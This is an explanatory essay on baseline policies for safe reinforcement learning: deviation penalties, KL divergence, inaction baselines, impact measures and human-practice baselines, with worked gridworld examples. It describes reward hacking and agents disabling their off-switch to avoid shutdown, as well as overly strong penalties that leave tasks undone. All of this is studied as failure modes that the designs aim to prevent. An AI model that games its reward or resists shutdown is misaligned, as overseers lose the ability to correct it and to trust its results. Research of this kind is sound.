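# Baseline policies as a reference for safe behaviour: how to choose one, and what it costs to hold a learner to what people can predict

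## What is a baseline policy, and what is it for?

A baseline policy is a way of behaving that people trust enough to use as a standard for judging a machine that learns. The machine, or agent, can be anything that observes a situation and acts in it, such as a household robot, a program that sets insulin doses, or a chatbot. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. Designers add a baseline when they do not fully trust the reward. They then penalise or restrict the agent to the extent that it departs from the baseline.

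### Why the reward is not enough

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward, which is what the owner actually cares about, is one point for each clean room. The proxy reward, which is the score programmed into the robot, gives one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0), but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. In a well-known case from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect power-ups and ignored the course.

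It is hard to tell in advance which shortcuts in a proxy are harmless. Leaving only the kitchen out of the robot's score is harmless, because the proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Giving every room one point is also fine if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the flat score fails, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is strict, because a single wrongly ranked pair of policies is enough to fail it, even though training may never find that pair.

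Designers can't write down the true reward in full. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits a reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else in the environment. Designers think hard about the task, so they usually get that part roughly right. The other part has to cover whatever the agent might disturb along the way, and nobody can list all of that. But people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. A designer can therefore partly make up for the missing list by pointing to a way of behaving that leaves most things alone, such as a careful cleaner's. This is much easier than writing down everything the cleaner is careful about.

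The cleaner's actual behaviour is the trusted policy, but the designers often have only a learned copy of it in the computer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made such a copy when training its InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. The resulting model then served as the baseline for further training. Such a baseline deserves the trust placed in the contractors only to the extent that it imitates them accurately.

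### Effects, actions and results

People compare agents with baselines in three respects, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A baseline can be a reference for judging a robot's effects. The designer considers what the world would be like if the robot had followed the baseline, and measures how much the actual world differs. If the vase would still be on the shelf but is now broken, that difference counts against the robot, even if its movements were normal.

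In work on language models, the baseline is mostly a reference for actions. The designer asks how likely the baseline was to act as the learner did. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes penalties based on this likelihood as the most prominent way to keep a trained model close to a reference model. The likelihood does not measure the consequences of an action. A robot that mops in an odd zigzag is far from the baseline in its actions even if it leaves the floor just as the baseline would have. An everyday action, such as sending one more email, can also have effects the baseline would never have produced.

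A baseline can also set a minimum standard for results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define baseline value as the expected true value if nobody deploys the agent, and call anything below it detrimental. This standard covers only results, so an agent can meet it however strangely it behaves. A broken vase is enough to fall below the baseline but is hardly a catastrophe, so they add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In their toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the lower point is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 leaves people with about half the value they would have had without it.

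One policy can serve in more than one of these roles. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward was short total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Their base policy followed a standard model of human driving. Under that policy, higher speed and shorter commutes go together, which is why a designer would choose speed as the proxy. The same policy also supplies the floor. If optimising speed leaves commuters worse off than they were under the base policy, the agent has hacked the reward. Marklund and colleagues object that any policy can be chosen as the reference in this scheme. An agent can fall short of an excellent reference without doing serious harm, and "worse than the reference" does not distinguish a slight shortfall from a disastrous one.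 The objection seems right if the aim is to define harm, but it matters less if the aim is to have a penalty for training.

Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use "baseline" in a different sense, unrelated to safety. There it means a number, usually the reward expected from the current situation, that the learning algorithm subtracts to make its estimates less noisy.

### The deviation penalty

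Most proposals that build a baseline into training share one form, which Lindner and colleagues set out for effects and which carries over to actions:

*reward for training = specified reward − λ × distance from the baseline*

The specified reward is called the proxy, and the amount subtracted from it is the deviation penalty. Designers have to choose the baseline, the way of measuring distance, and the strength λ (lambda), a number of zero or more that sets how many points are subtracted per unit of distance.

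The cleaning robot shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the baseline is a human cleaner who does the bedroom and the kitchen every day and never goes up to the attic. Let the distance be the number of rooms the robot treats differently from her, and keep the proxy that gives one point for cleaning the attic and none for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point but differs from the baseline in all three rooms, so it scores 1 − 3λ. Cleaning the whole house also earns 1 point but differs in only one room, so it scores 1 − λ. Copying the cleaner earns no points and has no penalty, so it scores 0.

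| Strength λ | What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | attic only | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | all three rooms | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

(With λ at zero every plan that includes the attic scores the same; the table assumes that the robot stops once nothing more pays.)

A mild penalty for departing from the cleaner's behaviour leaves the house in the best state, because the cleaner's habits include what the proxy left out. A strong penalty makes the robot copy the cleaner, so the attic stays dirty. Cleaning the attic as well would be a beneficial shift, which is a departure from the baseline that people would welcome if they understood its results, but the penalty applies to it as to any other departure. Lindner and colleagues point out more generally that an agent's impact can be neutral or even positive, while a plain measure of distance penalises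 all of it.

The results in the table depend on the baseline and on how distance from it is measured. If the baseline is a robot that never leaves its dock, a mild penalty makes the learner clean only the attic, and a strong one makes it clean nothing. If the baseline is still the human cleaner, but distance depends only on how many rooms are cleaned and not which ones, the robot cleans the attic and one other room at any strength of λ, for a true reward of 2. In practice, designers also don't have the true reward in the table's last column. If they could compute it, they would train on it, so they have to set λ without directly seeing its effect.

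### KL divergence

For actions, the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of choosing an action and the baseline's, with each action weighted by how often the agent chooses it. At every step of training, Ouyang and colleagues multiplied this log-ratio by a coefficient β (beta), which corresponds to λ, and subtracted the result from the reward.

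Say the robot meets a cable on the floor and can drive round it or over it. The baseline drives round 99 times in 100. The agent does each half the time. For driving over, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, with a natural logarithm of 3.91. For driving round it is 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.51, with a logarithm of −0.68. The average is

*0.5 × 3.91 + 0.5 × (−0.68) ≈ 1.61*

An agent identical to the baseline would get a penalty of 0. With a strength of 0.1, the new habit lowers the robot's score by about 0.16 points each time it meets a cable, so the habit scores higher than the baseline in training only if it earns more than that in extra reward.

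KL divergence is asymmetric. If the two policies were swapped, so that the baseline split evenly and the agent drove round 99 times in 100, the divergence would be only 0.64. The divergence rises little when the agent gives up something the baseline often does, but a lot when it takes up something the baseline almost never does. If the baseline drove over cables once in a million times, an agent that split evenly would have a divergence of 6.2, and if the baseline never did so, the divergence would be infinite. This property makes KL divergence attractive as a safeguard, since many of the outcomes people fear would require actions that trusted people practically never perform. But KL divergence doesn't measure harm, so the figure would still be 1.61 if the detour led across a wet floor and driving over the cable were the better plan.

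### The alignment tax

The alignment tax of a safety measure is whatever developers give up by using it. The earliest use of the term that Wiktionary records is an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry includes a forerunner, Yudkowsky's February 2017 page "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). *Alignment Tax*, an Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry by markovial, still uses the term broadly, counting extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. It places every real case between two extremes. At one extreme, making a system safe takes nothing away, so there is no reason to go without safety. At the other, the safe system loses all its performance, so people must choose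 between an unsafe system and no system.

Experimenters define the tax more narrowly. For Sun and colleagues, it is a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so it can be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues placed a long text modelling helpful and honest conversation before programming problems. Their smaller models then solved fewer problems, while their two largest solved more. Those models are long out of date, but the results still give reason not to assume that safety and usefulness must trade off against each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, also warns against that assumption and recommends measuring the two together.

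A test score is itself a proxy, though, and a model can score lower while becoming more useful for most of what customers ask. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported an "alignment tax" because their training lowered GPT-3's results on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Yet people who compared answers to ordinary requests preferred those of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers later recovered much of the loss in test scores by mixing some of the original training text into the process.

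With a deviation penalty, proxy reward and true reward can move in opposite directions. In the robot's table, a strong penalty lowers the proxy reward from 1 to 0 but raises the true reward from 1 to 2. Someone who measured only the proxy would conclude that the penalty had wiped out all the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in simulations of traffic, epidemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and in a language-model experiment. Optimising the proxy alone produced less true reward than the base policy, while a suitable penalty for leaving the base policy could produce more. The loss that matters here is forgone true reward, so losing points that an agent earned by hacking doesn't count. In the robot's case, the strong penalty gave up the attic, worth one point of true reward, and the mild penalty did not.

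Using a baseline raises two problems. The first is finding one that is safe in tasks much more complicated than the three-room example, where doing nothing may cause harm and even the people worth copying make mistakes. The second is working out how much better than the baseline an agent could do, and how much of that improvement it has to give up to stay close to the baseline.

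## Can doing nothing serve as the baseline?

Doing nothing is the easiest baseline to describe. Nobody has to write out a careful cleaner's habits or train a model to imitate her, and the same instruction seems to fit both a cleaning robot and a factory arm. Most research on side effects, which are changes to the surroundings that a task did not call for, has therefore compared the agent with an idle version of itself. But this baseline is not fully defined until the designer decides when the idleness begins and how to count harm that arrives long after the action that caused it.

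### Three versions of the baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the baseline and the measure of distance as separate choices and tested them in combination. Let sₜ be the state of the world at step t, and let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. The penalty at each step is λ × d(sₜ, bₜ), where d is the distance and bₜ is the baseline state. There are three candidates for bₜ:

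| Baseline | Formula for bₜ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | the world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | N applied t times to s₀ | the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | N(sₜ₋₁) | the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action |

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency* (2019), and Krakovna's group adopted a variant when they revised their paper.

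A vase on a conveyor belt shows how the three differ. The vase breaks when it reaches the end of the belt, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. Suppose that an untouched vase falls at step 3, that the robot can take it off at step 1, and that if the robot puts it back at step 2 it falls at step 4. Let the distance be 1 when the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. With λ at 1, these are the penalties at steps 1 to 6:

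| Baseline | Takes the vase off and stops | Takes it off, then puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (total 3) |
| Inaction | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 (total 4) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 (total 1) |
| Stepwise inaction | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 1) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 2) |

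(Rollouts are a repair to the stepwise baseline, explained below.)

With the starting state as baseline, the robot correctly saves the vase, because it would be penalised if the vase broke. But it would receive the same penalty for a change it should allow. Krakovna and colleagues also put a dish of sushi on the belt, with a hungry customer at the end. If the robot leaves the dish alone and the customer eats it at step 3, the penalties are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, for a total of 4. If the robot takes the dish away, the total is 0. This fault, where an agent acts to prevent changes it did not cause, is called interference. Such an agent would also resist improvements that people make themselves. In the toy world of Marklund and colleagues, those improvements account for about 3.7 of the 7.8 points of baseline value, and the starting state accounts for the other 4.1.

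The inaction baseline removes this fault, because the customer also eats the sushi in the idle world. But the vase breaks in the idle world too, so from step 3 on an unbroken vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The robot in the experiment earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. With the penalties above, it scores 50 − 4 = 46 points if it then keeps the vase safe, and 50 − 1 = 49 if it puts the vase back and lets it break. Undoing the effects of earlier actions to return to the baseline is called offsetting. Lindner and colleagues argue that it happens because designers reward the event that marks completion, here the vase leaving the belt, and leave out the consequence that made the task worth doing.

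The stepwise baseline removes the motive for offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing for a step leaves it there, so a whole vase no longer counts as a departure from the baseline. However, the zeros in the table point to a different fault: the penalty misses any harm that takes more than one step to occur. Putting a vase on the belt incurs no penalty, because the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline.

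Turner's group describe each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. That could be how people arranged things before the agent came, the processes already running, or processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does, such as people responding to it. Each assumption is plausible for some part of a house or factory, which may be why no single baseline works everywhere.

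### Delayed harm and inaction rollouts

An inaction rollout is a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from some point on. To judge an action, the designer runs one rollout from the state the action led to and another from the state that would have followed an idle step. If the two futures differ, the agent immediately receives a penalty for the difference. In the vase example, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for taking the vase off, because the vase would otherwise have broken, and another penalty of 1 for putting it back. The robot now has a reason to leave the vase off.

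Adding rollouts can change a penalty a great deal. Turner's group describe a robot that people will switch off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the robot could collect a point for each step it stays on, with each point worth 0.996 of the one before, and the penalty is the difference an action makes to that total, compared with doing nothing. Disabling the switch now secures 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling it secures 249, so a comparison without rollouts gives a penalty of only 1. In a rollout, the robot keeps doing nothing and is shut down, so the penalty is close to 250.

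Rollouts need a model that predicts what the world does while the agent is idle, and they still miss some delayed harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. With the same whole-or-broken distance, opening the door brings a penalty of 1, since the vase breaks in the rollout that follows. After that, the idle future already contains a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Shutting it changes the idle future and adds another 1, so the agent does better to walk away. Under the plain inaction baseline, the door would still be shut and the vase whole, so the agent would keep being penalised until it prevented or undid the damage.

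Lindner and colleagues object that the simulated agent in the rollouts takes one action and then does nothing. A robot that jumps therefore can't plan its landing, and the penalty for jumping includes a fall that would never happen in reality. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. That would be more realistic, but the penalty would then depend on the policy it is helping to train.

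### Measuring distance by lost options

Distance can be measured by whether an object is whole or broken when there is only one vase, but a designer who had to choose such a feature for every object would be back to writing a list. Both research groups therefore measured distance by what the agent could still do afterwards.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, starts from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Let R(x; y) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ is a number just below 1. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. The distance is then

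*d(sₜ, bₜ) = average over all states y of max(R(bₜ; y) − R(sₜ; y), 0)*

The cut-off at zero means that only losses count. With two vases, the world has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If γ is set to 1, so that travel time is ignored, breaking the first vase puts two of the four states permanently out of reach, which gives a distance of 1/2 from the untouched room. Breaking both puts three out of reach and gives 3/4. A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline state, gives 1 in both cases, so a robot that had already broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

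Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer picks a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task, and the penalty is

*sum over goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |*

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The designer divides the sum by the agent's total ability to pursue the goals after an idle step, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. The goals can be random. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment with every goal that needs something the equipment could make. An agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the one its designers meant, once they notice their mistake and correct the reward.

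The vertical bars make the penalty count gains in ability as well as losses. Counting gains discourages the robot from disabling its off-switch, though it also penalises gains nobody minds, such as becoming better at what its owner wants. A robot that people have switched off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue nearly every goal. Disabling the switch would go unpenalised if the measure counted only losses, but it becomes one of the most heavily penalised things the robot can do when gains are included. Krakovna's group acknowledge that penalising every difference can hold the agent back from creating desirable change more than penalising only decreases does.

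### What the gridworld experiments found

Both groups tested their ideas before 2020 with very simple learners in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. These experiments can show that a design creates a bad incentive, but they are weak evidence that a design would be safe elsewhere.

Krakovna and colleagues tested each of the three baselines with the crude measure, with relative reachability and with attainable utility. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored the agents on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the behaviour the test was built to catch.

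On the sushi board, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting state as baseline, because the agent took the sushi, and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. On the vase board, the agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while relative reachability in its usual form with the inaction baseline scored 0, because the agent put the vase back. So on both boards, a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. All the stepwise versions did well with the vase. The only inaction version that left the vase safe was the one whose measure ignored travel time and counted only losses. Under that measure, taking the vase off the belt was reversible and so incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

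A third board had a box in the agent's way. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere recoverable. The crude measure scored 0 with every baseline, since both pushes made the exact starting position unreachable. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

In their study, Turner and colleagues removed one design choice at a time. Their agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 hidden points for causing the side effect. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions. The five boards tested whether the agent would wedge a crate in a corner (options), bump into a person (damage), disable its off-switch (correction), rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt (offset), or block a pallet on its way to a person (interference).

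| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
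| without a model for rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The failures occurred where one would expect from the arguments. Turner's group also found that five random goals were enough on the options board, which supports their idea that abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. They did not attribute the difference to their distance measure, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains.

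The experiments were easier than real use in two ways. Turner's penalised agents, except for the version without a model, had perfect models of their boards, and Krakovna's group used a perfect model to work out the effects of idle steps. Krakovna's group also chose the strength λ that gave the highest hidden score on each board, but designers in practice cannot see that score.

### When undoing an action is the right thing to do

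The stepwise baseline was the favourite after these tests, largely because it prevents offsetting. As the door example shows, this can also be a drawback, since shutting the door behind you is a form of offsetting. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that this tradeoff is built into the stepwise design. The baseline already includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the agent has no reason to undo either the task's good effects or harm that is on its way.

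Her starkest case is a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. If the driving agent then does nothing, the car rolls through a red light and hits a pedestrian. The rollout counts the collision against the decision to accelerate, even if the car later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so it no longer counts as damage, and braking is a departure from the default. In the discussion under the post, Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on low-impact AI since at least 2017, replied that the example shows the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time.

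Vika proposed returning to the plain inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the task's results. The designer would reward the robot at every step the vase is whole, instead of once when the vase leaves the belt. In the worked example, from the third step on, the robot would then gain 1 point per step for a whole vase and lose λ for differing from the idle world. The fix therefore works only if λ is below 1, so that the penalty is weaker than the reward. For tasks with rare, one-off rewards, she suggested restarting the idle comparison whenever the agent earns one. After step 1, the idle world would then contain a vase standing safely beside the belt, and putting the vase back on the belt would count as a departure from that world.

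Lindner and colleagues accept the diagnosis and give a rule for telling the two kinds of offsetting apart. It is desirable for the agent to undo things it did only as a means, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of finishing the task, such as the vase being unbroken. They raise three objections to relying on the task reward to prevent the undesirable kind. First, the finished state can have bad side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore them. Second, many tasks have no finishing point. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. They prefer to draw a causal graph of the task and keep the agent from undoing whatever follows from the goal. They had no method for tasks without a clear goal state, and they called offsetting unsolved.

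In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues tried to put the approach on firmer ground. Side effects matter, on their account, because people may want something else done in the same place later. So the agent earns a bonus for its ability to reach randomly chosen future goals. On its own, this bonus would make the robot take the sushi, since a future goal might involve it. To prevent that, the researchers imagine a reference agent that followed the baseline policy from the beginning, and the bonus for a goal depends on whichever of the two would get there later:

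*bonus for goal i = γ^max(n, n′)*

Here n is the number of steps the real agent would need and n′ the number the reference agent would need. If γ is 0.9 and the real agent could reach a goal in two steps but the reference agent would need five, the goal is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Without the comparison, it would be worth 0.9² = 0.81. A goal the reference agent could never reach is worth nothing. Becoming more able than the reference agent therefore brings no benefit and no penalty.

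This led to a precise definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the bonus is its only reward, any policy earns more than the baseline policy. Krakovna's group proved that their bonus creates no such incentive in worlds without chance events.

In the gridworlds, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects on every board where the researchers could run it, but it ran out of memory on the largest board, which had three boxes and three coins. A learned approximation handled that board but left about 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 when the agent had no bonus. The approximation left only 0.12 on the simplest board, so it was already becoming less reliable with just three boxes. The experiments also didn't test whether the agent would undo its own task, the fault that had made the inaction baseline unpopular, because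 the vase stood in the agent's path instead of riding on a belt.

### When the agent is already in charge

All of this assumes that an idle agent is harmless. That is usually true for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it is false for any task that needs continuous control. An agent that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash, yet the stepwise baseline compares each of its actions with letting go of the wheel at that moment. The plain inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

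A crash in the baseline also removes the penalty for any other damage the crash would have caused. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggested "following the road" as a better default, but found it hard to define in a way that would apply to other tasks.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner's group want it to represent a safe policy. In Krakovna's 2020 paper, it explicitly represents whatever happens by default, however bad, and is used to filter out outcomes the agent did not cause. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact measure shouldn't first assess whether the default is good, since letting someone die feels different from leaving them unharmed. She answered that if the person would have died had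 the agent never been deployed, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. That is reasonable for an agent newly introduced into a situation, but much less convincing for one already driving a car, because the passengers gave up other means of steering when they handed over control.

The length of the idle period also matters. A simulated episode has an obvious starting point, but a system that has managed a warehouse for three years does not. If it had done nothing for all that time, the world would be so different that the comparison would give little guidance about today's work.

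Doing nothing is also a difficult baseline in chaotic systems such as the weather, where a tiny disturbance grows until the later states look nothing alike. Lindner's group observe that almost any movement by the robot then leads to a world far from the one in which it stays idle. A strong penalty on that distance makes the agent do nothing, while a penalty weak enough to let it move may no longer prevent real damage, because ordinary chaotic change and serious harm both produce large distances. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, since a poor forecaster would never notice that its movements had changed next month's rain. Describing the world in coarser terms helps only partly, because the weather is itself a coarse feature. Armstrong and his co-author Benjamin Levinstein had suggested comparing probabilities instead of single histories. Rain next month may be about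 as likely whether or not the robot crosses the room, so the difference would mostly vanish. As of 2021, Lindner's group knew of nobody who had turned this into a working method.

One alternative to doing nothing is some simple, competent behaviour. Lindner's group mention safe policies designed by experts, and Alex Turner, in the discussion of the trade-off post, proposed training a "dumber" policy to stand in for doing nothing at each step. Either way, somebody has to supply the behaviour, and human practice is the obvious source.

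### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more general argument against the approach. He thought it hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent any catastrophe) and useful (compatible with the agent getting worthwhile things done) all at once. Researchers were aiming for objectivity and safety, so he expected their measures to lose much of their usefulness.

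In Turner and colleagues' experiments, finishing the task ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any other goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ, the penalty's strength, against a reward of 1, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. On their off-switch board, the best possible outcome was for the robot to let people switch it off with the task undone. Lindner and colleagues give an example in which no penalty strength works. An agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste it releases. If the reaction with the least waste yields mostly poison, and another yields a larger amount of harmless oxygen, the agent prefers the poison. A stronger penalty eventually makes the agent shut the plant down, but never makes it switch to oxygen. To switch, it would need to know something about human values, namely that people mind poison.

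Turner's results with random goals are the best evidence on the other side, since his agents did useful work and avoided damage without any information about what people care about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the method also scales to more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, with little extra computation and no loss in task performance. These results count against a strong reading of Shah's claim, on which objectivity alone would make an agent useless. They don't address the safety part of his claim, because nothing in these worlds resembles a catastrophe, and Turner writes that he has no approach that reliably keeps AI agents from seeking power.

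The people who developed these measures also partly conceded the point about objectivity. Under Krakovna's post, Koen Holtman asked how a vehicle that must hit either a person, some pigeons or some cats could choose correctly just by counting lost options. Turner thought a measure might not need to know what things mean to people in order to stop an agent from gathering power. He agreed that it would need to know this to prevent ordinary side effects, and noted that a vase broken on the far side of the planet would never affect the agent's own options. Krakovna also doubted that impact measures could work entirely without such knowledge, though she hoped agents could learn much of it from the way people have arranged the world. Shah's claim remains a conjecture, but by 2020 its main opponents had accepted a good part of it.

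Some work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the comparison with an idle agent but lets people decide which effects count. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only changes that its value estimates mark as negative. This spares good side effects, but it also removes the penalty on gains, which had discouraged agents from disabling the off-switch. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having a side effect if it changes something outside the agent, compared with a null action, and the agent can't quickly and freely reverse the change. Only things named in a contract count, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An idle baseline suits this kind of software better than it suits a car, because not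 sending a payment is usually well defined and harmless.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a newer way to choose λ, the strength of the penalty. It builds on attainable utility preservation but accepts any scoring function in place of the auxiliary goals, and it adjusts λ during operation to give a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. This addresses a concern raised by Lindner's group, that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. The guarantee can only be as good as the definition of a violation, which people have to provide.

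*RLVP* (2026) uses no baseline. It penalises particular destructive actions that a program can check for and pairs each penalty with a credit for the acceptable alternative, while keeping the reward for finishing the task as the main incentive. Across five training runs, agents took a sixth as many destructive actions as agents trained on outcomes alone. They also issued more productive commands, so they had not just become passive. For harms that somebody can name and check, this seems better than penalising every departure from inaction, but it does not protect against harms that nobody thought to list.

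## Can human or existing practice serve as the baseline?

A car on a motorway needs a baseline that keeps steering. There are four obvious candidates: what an average person would do, what selected experts would do, what a system already in use does, and what the overseer expected the agent to do. (The overseer is the person, group or assisted process that judges an agent's actions.)

### Four active baselines

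| Baseline | Competence | Situations covered | Faster, or in many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | fine for everyday tasks, poor for specialised ones | ordinary life | small slips add up |
| Selected experts | good within their field | those the experts have met, so few emergencies | one expert's blind spot appears everywhere |
| System already in use | known from its record, but may be mediocre | those it has handled so far | known only at its present scale |
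| Overseer's expectation | limited by what the overseer can imagine | unclear in unfamiliar situations | too many actions to form expectations about |

An average person's behaviour can serve as the baseline for tidying a kitchen, but not for setting an insulin dose, which most people don't know how to do. Averaging people's behaviour can also produce a policy that none of them would follow. Suppose half of all doctors treat an illness with drug A at both of two visits, and the other half use drug B at both. A policy that picks one of the two drugs at random at each visit matches the doctors' overall frequencies, but it switches drugs for half of its patients. To avoid this, the policy's choice at the second visit has to depend on what happened at the first. Copying a few experts with similar habits reduces the problem.

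Companies and hospitals usually start from the system they already have. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe managers who won't deploy an untested policy without some guarantee of how it compares with the current one. When a system has a long record, people know its results well, but those results may not be good. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the results of HIV treatment policies from the records of 8,916 synthetic patients. Historical treatment scored 3.35, about the same as choosing among four drug combinations at random (3.36), while a policy trained to maximise the outcome scored 6.06. The comparison is unfair to doctors, because the researchers approximated historical treatment by how often each combination was used overall, which leaves out any matching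 of drugs to patients. The result is still a reason to check how well existing practice performs before trusting it as a baseline.

People's behaviour is informative only about situations they have been in. Good drivers rarely skid, so recordings of their driving teach a learner little about how to recover from a skid. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) similarly notes that the data a company collects under its current strategy may give good estimates for only a limited range of options. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical arguments and some experimental evidence that a learned imitation of people adds a further risk.

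A baseline that serves only as a fallback can be much less capable. In the method of Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, a backup policy takes over whenever the learner proposes an action that looks too dangerous compared with what the backup would do. The backup has to be safe from the starting point, but it doesn't have to score well. The price is a possible loss of performance compared with the best policy:

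*loss ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε*

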